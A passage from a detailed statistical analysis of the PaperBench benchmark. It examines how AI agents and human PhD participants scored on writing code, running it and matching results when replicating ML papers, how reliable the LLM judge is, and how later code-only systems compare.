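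These were leading models in early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Their scores show where agents of that time earned and lost credit, but they don't measure what current agents can do.

### The scores

The table gives averages over the 20 papers, in percent, with standard errors. The last row covers only three papers.

| Agent | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Replication Score |
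|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 21.0 ± 0.8 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 ± 1.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.2 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 9.8 ± 0.0 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 7.7 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.1 ± 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BasicAgent | 5.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3.2 ± 0.2 |
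| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 5.1 ± 0.8 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 2.6 ± 0.2 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 ± 1.1 | 4.5 ± 1.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 24.4 ± 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 27.5 ± 1.6 | 1.1 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 16.1 ± 0.1 |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 16.4 ± 1.4 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 8.5 ± 0.8 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 ± 1.0 | 7.4 ± 1.1 | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 26.0 ± 0.3 |
| Best of three people, 3 papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

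In every row, the Code Development score is at least three times the Execution score. Only o1 had an Execution score above 2%, and only its 36-hour run had a Result Match score above 1%.

An Execution score of 4.5% is an average of partial scores, not the share of attempts that ran. An agent could get it by earning 90% of the execution credit on one paper and none on the other 19, or by earning 4.5% on each. Starace and colleagues report the separate scores only as averages, so the spread of the execution credit is unknown.

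The standard errors measure how much an average changed from one round of 20 attempts to the next. They come from two rounds instead of three for the level scores of Gemini and of o1 with IterativeAgent. Scores on individual papers varied much more. On the paper about neural networks that solve differential equations, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 21.4%, 0% and 28.9% in its three attempts. Because of this variation, PaperBench recommends several attempts per paper.

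These standard errors don't include the uncertainty from the choice of papers. Averaged over three attempts, o1's scores with IterativeAgent ranged from 9.8% on a paper about fine-tuning reinforcement-learning systems to 46.6% on one about statistical inference with diffusion models. If the 20 papers were a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of o1's 24.4% score would be about 2.4 points instead of 0.7.

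The Result Match scores are too close to zero to rank the agents. With BasicAgent, o3-mini scored 0.4% and o1 scored 0%, although o1 is much better at writing code. But o3-mini's standard error is as large as its score, and a single passed leaf in one of the smallest rubrics could account for the entire score.

The team gave ten attempts a score of zero for using blacklisted websites. Six were by Gemini, three by R1 and one by GPT-4o, so these penalties don't explain the best agents' low scores either.

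### Claude wrote more and o1 ran more

With BasicAgent, Claude scored higher than o1 on code (35.4% versus 19.5%) but lower on execution (1.8% versus 5.7%). The execution difference of 3.9 points is more than three times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance, although three rounds give only a rough estimate of that error.

o1 earned about three times as much execution credit as Claude, even though it often had less time to get its code running because it frequently ended its attempts early. Claude was the only model that didn't, so if working time explained the difference, Claude would have scored higher on execution.

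Claude has the higher Replication Score, at 21.0% to 13.2%, because the difference in code is so much larger. The six models with BasicAgent rank in the same order by Replication Score as by code, except that the bottom two, Gemini and o3-mini, trade places, with only a tenth of a point between them on code. Someone who needs an agent to run experiments could therefore pick the wrong one by looking at the Replication Score.

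o1 kept its execution lead over Claude with IterativeAgent, and there it also led on code. Being forced to continue more than doubled o1's code score without raising its Execution score. Claude's code score fell by eight points with this scaffold, so even the ranking on code depends on the program around the model.

### How people did

For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. The team selected them by CV and then by a test on machine learning and git, a tool for managing versions of code.

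The participants worked on four of the 20 papers, with three independent attempts at each. They took the papers they felt most confident about replicating. They received the same paper files and addendum as the agents, nearly the same instructions, and an A10 GPU. In four attempts they used a more powerful A100 because no A10 was available. The team expected this to make little difference, since the fresh run still took place on an A10.

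Participants could work however they liked, including with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, as long as they avoided the blacklisted websites. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours. Time when an experiment ran unattended overnight also counted. After the first week, the team graded all three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue.

People's best attempts had an average Replication Score of 41.4% after 48 hours of work on three papers, and o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. The comparison excludes a fourth paper, about adapting a model to new data without retraining it, because work on it ended at 24 hours. In its extended run, o1 led early on, and people overtook it only after 24 hours.

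People's scores also dropped steeply, from 72.4% for code to 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for results. Like the AI agents, people had a large gap between written code and matched results, even though most of the study's design favoured them. They had four times as long as the agents in the main experiment, chose papers that suited them, could use AI tools, and had only their best attempt counted.

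The human score counts only the best attempt, which matters because the agents' scores average all of their attempts. If o1 with IterativeAgent were also scored only on its best attempt at each paper, its average over the 20 papers would rise from 24.4% to 29.8%. The comparison is inexact because the team picked the human attempt that was best after a week, before anyone knew which would end up highest. But it suggests that selection accounts for several points of the human lead, though not all of it.

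Lack of time may explain some of the drop in human scores. The 48 hours amount to six eight-hour working days. A participant who spent four of them reading the paper and writing code would have had little time left for experiments that train for hours, especially on one GPU. The low Result Match score doesn't show what the same people could have done with another month or a better machine.

People's Execution score was 28% of their code score, a higher proportion than for most agents. The proportion was 10% for o1 with IterativeAgent and 5% for Claude with BasicAgent. With BasicAgent, o1 had about the same proportion as people, 29%, but its code score was much lower than theirs. On Result Match, the last level, people scored 8.9%, more than six times the best agent score of 1.4%.

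Each score covers different leaves with different weights, so these ratios don't measure how often code turned into running experiments. The human scores also cover three papers, while the agents' cover 20. Starace and colleagues don't publish o1's separate code, execution and result scores on those three papers, so it is unclear how much of the humans' 14.8-point lead came from writing better code and how much from running it.

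### The same agent on Code-Dev

On PaperBench Code-Dev, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 43.4%, with a standard error of 0.8. Its Code Development score on full PaperBench was almost the same, at 43.3%, so skipping execution doesn't seem to have improved its code. Its Replication Score on full PaperBench, which also counts execution and results, was 24.4%, 19 points below its Code-Dev score.

Nearly all of o1's rise from 24.4% to 43.4% on Code-Dev comes from excluding the Execution and Result Match leaves from the average. Its Code-Dev score differs from its earlier code score by only 0.1 points, so o1 doesn't seem to have written better code when it didn't have to run anything.

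The match could be partly luck, since the true difference could be two or three points in either direction, given the combined error of the two scores. Two effects could also have cancelled out, for example if o1 wrote slightly better code but the judge, which uses a different prompt on Code-Dev, graded it more strictly. Even so, a hidden improvement of three points would account for less than a sixth of the rise.

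It isn't very surprising that o1's code was no better on Code-Dev. Agents' scripts on full PaperBench finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most agents weren't spending hours on long experiments. If so, dropping the requirement to run them would free up little time. An agent that spent half its attempt training models might score higher on code in Code-Dev than on the full benchmark. The original study ran Code-Dev with only one agent, so this remains possible for others.

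### How much of the total is credit for code

Starace and colleagues don't report how much each kind of leaf contributed to the Replication Scores, but the table is enough for an estimate. It requires two assumptions. One is that each leaf keeps its original share of the weight in the separate scores, which is one of the two possible rules described earlier. The other is that code, execution and results have the same shares of the weight in every rubric. Call these shares a, b and c, which add up to 1. As in the earlier worked example, the Replication Score is then the weighted sum of the three separate scores. For o1 with IterativeAgent:

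24.4 = 43.3a + 4.5b + 0.0c

There are three unknown shares and only two equations, so the answer is a range. The credit for code is lowest if all the weight that isn't on code is on execution, where o1 earned something, and none is on results, where it earned nothing. In that case b = 1 − a:

- 24.4 = 43.3a + 4.5 × (1 − a)
- a = (24.4 − 4.5) ÷ (43.3 − 4.5) = 0.513
- Credit for code = 0.513 × 43.3 = 22.2 points, or 91% of 24.4

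At the other extreme, all the remaining weight is on results and code accounts for the whole 24.4 points. The same calculation for other rows gives these ranges:

| Attempts | Replication Score | Lowest credit for code | Highest credit for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 22.2 points (91%) | 24.4 points (100%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 20.2 points (96%) | 20.7 points (99%) |
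| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 10.6 points (80%) | 13.2 points (100%) |
| Best of three people, 3 papers | 41.4 | 29.2 points (71%) | 37.1 points (90%) |

Nearly all the points in the two highest 12-hour agent scores came from writing code. People earned 4 to 12 points by running code and matching results, while o1 with IterativeAgent earned at most about 2.

Strictly speaking, the assumption of equal shares is false, because the rubrics differ a lot in how many leaves of each kind they have. With BasicAgent, o3-mini scored higher than Gemini on all three levels but had a lower Replication Score (2.6% against 3.2%), which would be impossible if every rubric had the same shares. Gemini probably earned its code credit on papers where code counts for more.

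A weaker estimate doesn't depend on equal shares. On any paper, the Execution leaves can't add more to the Replication Score than the paper's Execution score, which is what they would add if they held all the weight. The same limit applies to the Result Match leaves and the Result Match score, under either weighting rule. So at most 4.5 of o1's 24.4 points came from execution and none from results, which means at least 82% came from code. For Claude, at most 2.5 of 21.0 points came from execution and results together, so at least 88% came from code.

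For people, this method gives a lower limit of 29% on the credit for code, which is too low to be useful. The claim that agents relied on code more than people did therefore depends on the assumption of equal shares, and on only three papers.

The equal-shares estimate puts code at 51% to 56% of the weight based on o1's scores with IterativeAgent, and at 57% to 59% based on Claude's with BasicAgent. An agent that wrote perfect code but never ran it would then get a Replication Score between 50% and 60%. Code's estimated share is lower on the three papers in the human baseline, at 40% to 51%, so such an agent could score about as high there as the people, who ran some of their experiments and matched a few of the results.

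Claude's Replication Score was 21%, but its Result Match score, which measures success in reproducing the papers' results, was 0.7%. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, a news article about the benchmark, incorrectly presents the 21% as that success rate.

### Scores since the original study

OpenAI continued to use PaperBench after the original study, in the system cards it publishes with new models to describe their safety tests. PaperBench was one of the tests for AI self-improvement. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in that category if it performs like a capable mid-career research engineer.

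OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports scores on a version of PaperBench with ten of the 20 papers, each of which needs less than 10 gigabytes of external data. The models had no web access, and the scores reflect single attempts, not the best of several. Among OpenAI's models, gpt-5-thinking scored highest. The card shows the scores only in a chart and doesn't give separate scores for code, execution and results.

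OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) tests GPT-5.2-Codex, a model specialised in coding, on the same kind of ten-paper subset. The model scored higher than any previous OpenAI model, including GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The addendum again charts total scores without breaking them down by level. OpenAI concluded from PaperBench and its other self-improvement tests that the model was below the High threshold.

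These totals aren't comparable with the original ones, because the average depends heavily on which ten papers are in the subset. With IterativeAgent, o1 averaged 33% on the ten papers where it scored highest and 16% on the ten where it scored lowest. Papers with small datasets may also be easier to run, since an agent spends less time on downloads and can finish more training on one GPU. Web access and the amount of reasoning the models could do also differed from the original runs.

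In the rankings, newer OpenAI models score higher than older ones, but the rankings don't show whether the improvement came from better code or from experiments that ran and matched the paper's results. Perfect code alone could earn more than half of the full score, so an agent could more than double o1's 24.4% without matching any results. This matters for the High threshold because a research engineer has to get experiments to work, and an agent's total score can rise a lot without any evidence that it can do that.

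OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex lists two self-improvement tests, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, and no longer includes PaperBench. In Monorepo-Bench, a model writes code from a description of a change to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests check the code. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a model has to use old code, logs and experiment data to diagnose 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

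OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) also omits PaperBench. It lists the same two tests and MLE-Bench, in which models train machine-learning systems for past data-science competitions and succeed if they would have won at least a bronze medal. MLE-Bench was missing from the February card, so a test's absence from one or two cards doesn't mean that OpenAI has abandoned it.

The replacements cover part of what PaperBench's Execution and Result Match leaves measure. Monorepo-Bench gives credit only if the code passes its tests when it runs, and MLE-Bench only if the trained system performs well enough. But neither requires a model to build a research project from a paper, so a high score on either wouldn't establish that the model can replicate a paper.

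OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 includes results from a different replication benchmark, ReproBAIT, which measures whether agents can independently reproduce AI models for biology from published papers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the model. A GPT-5.6 variant labeled "railfree" scored 85%, and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. Both scores are far higher than any Replication Score in the original PaperBench study, but the papers and grading are different. The card gives only one percentage per model, so readers can't tell how much of the credit was for code and how much was for models that worked as published.

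## Whether the grading itself could produce the gap

The same judge grades all three kinds of leaf, but it applies a different question and sees different files for each. The drop in o1's scores with IterativeAgent, from 43.3% for code to 4.5% for execution, could therefore come partly from the grading. The judge may be too generous with code, or the Execution leaves may require too much at once. The averages may also be unreliable, since they cover only 20 papers.

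### How often the judge agrees with people

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a collection of partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a small development set. Some of the replications were new, and others were modified versions of the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the team treated their grades as correct.

The team used F1 to measure agreement, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of leaves the judge passed that people also passed. Recall is the share of leaves people passed that the judge also passed.

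F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect judge has an F1 of 1. The table shows the results for five models and for random grading, averaged over the papers.

| Judge | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grades | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini, the judge in the main experiments | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
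| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

As a judge, o3-mini came close to the human grades on results, but on code it scored only 0.72, about halfway between a random judge and a perfect one. Starace and colleagues consider that acceptable for tracking progress on code. A better judge was hard to find at the time, since o1 did only slightly better on code and cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini.

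The judge is therefore least accurate on the leaves where agents earned nearly all their credit.

### What errors could do to the code score

A judge can make two kinds of error, passing a bad leaf or failing a good one. If errors are equally common on heavy and light leaves, then:

observed score = true score × (1 − wrong-fail rate) + (1 − true score) × wrong-pass rate

Suppose the judge wrongly passed 20% of bad code leaves and wrongly failed 20% of good ones. An observed score of 43.3% would then mean a true score of 38.8%, because 0.388 × 0.8 + 0.612 × 0.2 = 0.433. Other error rates give other answers:

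| Bad leaves passed | Good leaves failed | True score behind an observed 43.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 55.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 38.8% |
| 20% | 0% | 29.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 22.2% |
| 40% | 0% | 5.5% |

If the true code score were 5%, about the same as o1's Execution score, the judge would have to pass about 40% of the leaves that should have failed for the score to reach 43%.

An F1 of 0.72 doesn't rule out that the grading produced the gap, because a lenient judge and a strict one can both have that F1. Suppose 50 of 100 leaves are good. A judge that passes all the good leaves and 39 of the 50 bad ones would report a score of 89%, and a judge that passes 28 good leaves and no bad ones would report 28%. Both have an F1 of 0.72. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends using human grades to measure separately how often a judge passes bad leaves and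 how often it fails good ones, which shows whether it is lenient or strict. Starace and colleagues report an overall precision and recall of 0.83 each for o3-mini, but not these two error rates for code leaves.

The scores of weaker agents give some indication of how often the judge passes bad code. A judge that passed 40% of bad code leaves would give a score of 40% even to an agent that wrote nothing. The o3-mini judge gave GPT-4o and Gemini code scores of only 7.7% and 5.0%, so it passed at most about 8% of the bad leaves in their submissions.

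Those agents probably left out most of the required code, and a judge can easily spot missing code. o1 wrote much more, and code that looks right but contains a mistake is harder to grade. Suppose the judge never passes missing code but passes half of all wrong code. Then o1's true score would be 27% if it attempted 60% of the required code, but only 7% if it attempted 80%. In the second case, nearly all the gap would come from the judge's errors.

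Evidence from other tasks doesn't settle whether a judge would be that lenient. *ReproAgent* cites a finding by Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) that even strong language models detect only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. PaperBench's judge has an easier task because each leaf specifies what to look for, but models can still miss a stated requirement. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributed 37% of eight models' wrong passes to bugs they had missed, such as the absence of a check that the task description explicitly required.

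Judges can also be too strict. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), two software-engineering researchers and a judge model independently decided whether 156 attempts to move a codebase to different technology were genuine. The judge disagreed with the researchers on 16 and was stricter in 14 of those. The judge was a newer model than o3-mini, and the benchmark took the majority of three verdicts, so the result doesn't show which way o3-mini leaned on PaperBench.

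### Errors on execution and results

The judge could also create a gap by failing Execution leaves that deserved to pass. If o1's true Execution score were as high as its code score, the judge would have had to fail about 90% of those leaves.

Here F1 is more informative, because a judge can't have a high F1 if it fails most good leaves. By the formula above, an F1 of 0.82 requires a recall of at least 0.69, so the judge failed at most about 31% of good Execution leaves in JudgeEval. If it failed that share of o1's good leaves and passed no bad ones, o1's true Execution score would be 6.5% instead of 4.5%. For results, the judge failed at most about 11% of good leaves, which would raise the best agent score from 1.4% to 1.6%.

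These limits are approximate because the published F1 scores are averages. They also assume that the judge is as accurate on agents' submissions as on JudgeEval's, but a judge's accuracy can depend on the material. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. Changes in formatting, wording or length could affect the verdicts. Still, the judge would have to be far less accurate on agents' submissions than on JudgeEval's to hide an Execution score of 40%.

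### Leaves that require every run

Execution scores could be low even with a perfect judge if the leaves were too strict. The example leaf from the forgetting paper should fail if the script skips one of the seven setups. If a leaf requires ten runs and each has an independent 80% chance of success, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. An agent whose experiments mostly work would then fail most of its Execution leaves.

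Requiring several runs to succeed for each leaf could lower the Execution score a lot. If every Execution leaf passed only when ten independent runs all succeeded, a score of 4.5% would be consistent with 73% of individual runs succeeding.

In practice, runs in the same submission aren't independent, because they share code and a machine. A missing package or a bug in the data loader usually stops all of them, and fixing it lets all of them continue. If the ten runs always succeeded or failed together, the leaf would pass 80% of the time.

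Some rubrics also split the work much more finely than others, so an agent earns credit for each part it completes. The rubric for the paper on neural networks that solve differential equations has 1,815 Execution leaves, and three others have between 370 and 518 each. Four rubrics have ten or fewer.

If strict leaves were the main cause of the gap, Execution scores should be much higher on papers with finely split rubrics. Checking this requires scores by level for each paper, but Starace and colleagues publish only each paper's total score. With IterativeAgent, o1 averaged 27% on the four papers with the most Execution leaves and 30% on the four with the fewest, but these totals are mostly credit for code.

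There are two other reasons to doubt that strictness explains most of the gap. Agents' scripts finished within minutes on average, so many probably never attempted the full set of experiments. And people scored 20.4% for execution under the same kind of rubric, so it was possible to pass execution leaves, although people had more time and their score covers only three papers.

### Few papers and few attempts

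Scores also vary widely between attempts at the same paper, which adds to the uncertainty. On the paper about statistical inference with diffusion models, o3-mini with IterativeAgent scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4%. On a paper about choosing a small subset of training data, Claude with BasicAgent scored 12.8%, 10.3% and 36.4%. With only two or three attempts per paper, one unusually high or low score can change a paper's average by many points.

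The judge can give the same submission different grades, which adds some randomness to the scores. This is a greater problem for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, because its verdict on a paper requires every relevant requirement to pass, so one changed grade can reverse it. PaperBench averages over many leaves, which partly cancels out random errors but doesn't remove a consistent lean towards passing or failing.

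The choice of papers is unlikely to have produced the gap by chance. The spread of the level scores over the papers is unknown, but the standard error of an average is largest when every paper scores either 0% or 100%. In that case, the standard error over 20 papers is about 11 points for an average of 43.3% and about 5 points for o1's Execution score. The gap of 39 points is about two and a half times the sum of these worst-case errors, and the real spread is probably much smaller than in the worst case.

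The difference between execution and results is less certain. With BasicAgent, Claude scored 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for results, but the standard errors were 0.7 and 0.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The human scores are the least certain, because they come from the best attempts at only three papers and have no standard errors. The choice of papers can matter a lot, since o1 with IterativeAgent would average 13% on its three worst papers and 43% on its three best. The judge, o3-mini, may also score human code differently. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* found that every judge model it tested underrated human-written code. If o3-mini did the same, people's true code score would be above 72.4%, and their drop from code to execution would be larger. However, participants could use AI assistants, so some of their code may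 not have been written by hand.

### Later changes of judge

A search found no later studies that re-graded PaperBench submissions by kind of leaf or audited the benchmark's rubrics. Some newer studies use a different judge, but they also test different agents.

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran full PaperBench with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their best agent, a group of specialised models that communicate through shared files, averaged 33.7%. They also used newer models, a different GPU and a 24-hour limit, so comparing their scores with the original ones can't isolate the effect of the judge. They report only total scores. Grading one attempt at each of the 20 papers cost about $832, which they say seriously limits repeated evaluation.

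*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) grades Code-Dev submissions with a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, which had an F1 of 0.59 on code leaves in JudgeEval, compared with 0.45 for random grades. Code-only scores from this judge are not comparable with scores from o3-mini.

The choice of judge matters less in some other settings. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when models graded exam answers with a detailed rubric, the choice of model accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. PaperBench also has detailed rubrics, yet its judges differed widely in accuracy. A likely reason is that the exam rubrics included the official answers, which the study found to be the most important part of the rubric. A PaperBench code leaf describes what the code must do but usually includes no correct code to compare it with.

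The rubrics could also contain mistakes, even though the authors reviewed them. *PaperRepro* (2026) audited REPRO-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing social-science papers, and found problems in 13 of its 112 tasks, including incorrect labels. If the same proportion of PaperBench's execution credit were impossible to earn, excluding it would raise o1's Execution score from 4.5% to only 5.1%.

Researchers could test the code grades by running the code the judge passed. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) uses a similar method on 421 programming problems. It scores the same saved answers in three ways, by a judge's approval, by approval plus a check that the code parses as Python or another language, and by tests that run the code. PaperBench would need new tests to do this, because its fresh run executes only what the agent put in reproduce.sh.

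### How much of the gap remains

Most of the gap remains after a rough correction for judge error. If JudgeEval had equal numbers of good and bad code leaves and the judge misgraded both at the same rate, an F1 of 0.72 would mean that rate was 28%. Correcting for this lowers o1's code score from 43.3% to 34.8%. The largest correction for Execution leaves that the judge wrongly failed raises o1's Execution score to 6.5%. Together, the two corrections shrink the gap from 39 points to 28.

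This estimate doesn't correct for strict Execution leaves, and doing so could shrink the gap by an unknown amount. It also assumes the judge had no strong bias towards passing wrong code. If it did, much of o1's credited code could be wrong, and its true code score could be close to its Execution score. The low Result Match scores would barely change, because the judge agreed most closely with people on Result Match.

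## What a high code-only score shows about replication

Grading code alone is cheap, so several teams that have built replication systems since 2025 report only a score on PaperBench Code-Dev. The best of these scores exceed 73%, up from o1's 43.4% in the original study. It would be easy to infer that a system with such a score can nearly replicate papers. The inference needs three premises:

- A high code-only score means that the system wrote correct code for most of the paper.
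- Correct code would run and produce the paper's results.
- Systems that raise the code-only score also raise the full score.

The first premise depends on the judge, which agreed with people less on code than on execution or results. How often the judge passes wrong code is unknown.

The second premise is plausible for a complete and correct implementation, but a system can get a high code-only score with an implementation well short of that. Suppose a result depends on ten code leaves, and the system has an independent 74% chance of passing each. It would pass all ten only 5% of the time, compared with 60% if its chance on each leaf were 95%. In practice the failures would cluster, so even at 74% per leaf, more than 5% of results would have all their code in place.

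Code-Dev also gives full credit for correct code that would need a month of training on the available hardware.

The published scores allow a more direct check of the third premise.

### How well the code-only score predicts the full score

Starace and colleagues compared o1's scores on the two versions and found a correlation (Pearson's r) of 0.48, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The line that fits the scores best is:

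full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

The code-only score has a correlation of 0.48 with the full score, so it accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score (0.48² ≈ 0.23). Starace and colleagues call the correlation weak and expect Code-Dev to give a useful "preliminary noisy indication" of performance on PaperBench.

PaperBench doesn't specify whether the correlation's data points are papers or single attempts. Papers seem more likely, because there is no natural way to match an attempt on one version of the benchmark with an attempt on the other. With 20 papers as independent points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be close to zero or fairly strong.

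The fitted line predicts a full score of 24.5% at o1's average code-only score of 43.4%. This is very close to o1's actual average full score, as expected, because a fitted line always passes through the averages. The prediction for a single paper would typically be off by about ten points. At a perfect code-only score, far above o1's average, the line predicts a full score of 50%.

Some of the scatter is noise, since differences between attempts account for roughly 15% of the variation in o1's average full scores on the 20 papers. If o1's code-only scores are equally noisy, the correlation would be a little under 0.6 without this noise.

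The rubrics probably explain much of the rest. o1 earned almost all its credit for code, so its full score on a paper is roughly its code score multiplied by code's share of the weight in that rubric. For example, a 40% code score would give a full score of about 32% on a paper where code has 80% of the weight, and about 12% on one where it has 30%, even if o1 failed to run anything for either paper. The correlation therefore depends little on whether o1's better code led to working experiments.

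It also compares papers for one agent, while the third premise is about different systems. Across the six models that Starace and colleagues tested with BasicAgent, the correlation between the Code Development score and the Replication Score is 0.99. But by the earlier estimate, code makes up more than half of the Replication Score, so the two would rise together even if no agent ran any code. The correlation between the Code Development score and the Execution score is only 0.49, which is very weak evidence of a relationship when the sample is six models.

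A better test is to change something about an agent and see which scores move. PaperBench did this by switching three models from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent and by giving o1 more time. The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points.

| Change | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Replication Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | +23.8 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +11.2 |
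| o3-mini, BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | +11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | −7.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −4.9 |
| o1 with IterativeAgent, 12 to 36 hours | −0.9 | +2.9 | +1.4 | +1.6 |

In the first three rows, the full score moved in the same direction as the code score and about half as far, as expected from the third premise. But the execution and result scores hardly changed. o1 gained 11 points on the full benchmark without running more of its experiments or matching any results, so its higher score doesn't show that it came closer to replicating a paper.

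In the longer run, by contrast, o1's code score didn't improve, but o1 earned more for execution and matched some results for the first time. The increase in the execution score is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Only the people in the original study have both a code score above 70% and separate scores for the other levels. Their best attempts scored 72.4% on code and had a full score of 41.4%, compared with the 38% that o1's line predicts for that code score. Their Result Match score was only 8.9%, so someone can write most of a paper's code and still be far from replicating its findings.

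### Systems that score higher on code

Later systems raised the code-only score mainly by using a more structured procedure or a stronger base model. PaperCoder, by Seo and colleagues, divides the work into planning, analysis and coding. *ReproAgent*, which collects scores reported by several teams, lists PaperCoder at 45.1% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The same model scored 16.4% on code with IterativeAgent in the original study, so the procedure around a model can greatly affect its score.

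*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, from October 2025, gives agents a library of code from related research, called an executable knowledge graph. For each paper the agent must replicate, a program picks about ten related papers with public code. It splits their methods into separate techniques and pairs each technique with a short code sample that it has run and debugged. The agent can look up the techniques when it plans its work and the samples when it writes code. The library excludes every repository on PaperBench's blacklists.

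This study used PaperBench's official "lite" selection of five papers, with o3-mini as the judge, and reported the best of three attempts at each. BasicAgent and IterativeAgent had a one-hour limit. With o3-mini, the library raised PaperCoder's score from 42.3% to 53.2%. These scores can't be compared directly with averages over all 20 papers, because taking the best of three attempts raises the scores and the five papers may be easier or harder than the full set.

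ReproAgent, from August 2026, first lists everything a paper requires the code to do. It then searches related repositories for details the paper leaves out and assigns each requirement to a file. After writing the files, it checks them against the list, runs basic tests and repairs what fails, for at most five rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 73.7%.

The table shows the main code-only results.

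| System | Model | Papers and attempts | Code-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterativeAgent | o1 | 20 papers | 43.4% |
| PaperCoder | o3-mini | 20 papers | 45.1% |
| PaperCoder | o3-mini | 5 papers, best of 3 | 42.3% |
| PaperCoder with code library | o3-mini | 5 papers, best of 3 | 53.2% |
| PaperCoder with code library | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 papers, best of 3 | 60.3% |
| Deep-Reproducer | GPT-5 | 20 papers | 63.2% |
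| DeepCode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 papers, average of 3 | 73.5% |
| ReproAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 20 papers, 1 attempt | 39.7% |
| ReproAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 papers, 1 attempt | 73.7% |

The top two systems, ReproAgent and DeepCode (an open coding agent from 2025), are effectively tied. They used the same model, and each scored higher on ten of the 20 papers. ReproAgent leads by 0.2 points, which is much smaller than the likely error with one attempt per paper.

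The scores in ReproAgent's two rows differ by 34 points, although only the model changed. On the paper about forecasting what a language model will forget, it scored 87.6% with Claude and 16.8% with Gemini. A system's score therefore depends partly on its model, so comparing systems that use different models can't establish which procedure is better.

A more serious problem is that ReproAgent's main comparisons mix the two versions of the benchmark. *ReproAgent* reports an improvement of 53.9 points over BasicAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it lists at an average of 19.8%. But that figure is an average of full scores, which include execution and results. BasicAgent's Code Development score was 35.4%, as an appendix to the same paper correctly states. On code, the improvement is about 38 points, and some of that must come from using a newer Claude model.

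The comparison with Gemini has the same flaw. It puts ReproAgent's 39.7% above the 30.5% that Chen and colleagues' system, AiScientist, scored on full PaperBench. If code holds about 55% of the weight, AiScientist's code score could be lower than ReproAgent's only if it averaged at least 19% on the rest of the rubric. No agent in the original study came close to that on execution or results. AiScientist may well have written the better code, although the two scores could also differ because of the judge.

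### What raises the code-only score

Ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and retest the system without it, give the best evidence on why these systems score higher. With Gemini, ReproAgent's score fell by 18.1 points without related repositories and by 14.1 points without its list of requirements. The complete system did best on all 20 papers.

ReproAgent scored 53.8% with the list of requirements and 21.3% without it on a paper about reusing image classifiers through learned masks. The paper compares its method with four simpler ones and also tests versions of the method with parts removed. Without the list, the generated code had a working overall structure but left out these comparisons, which the rubric checks for.

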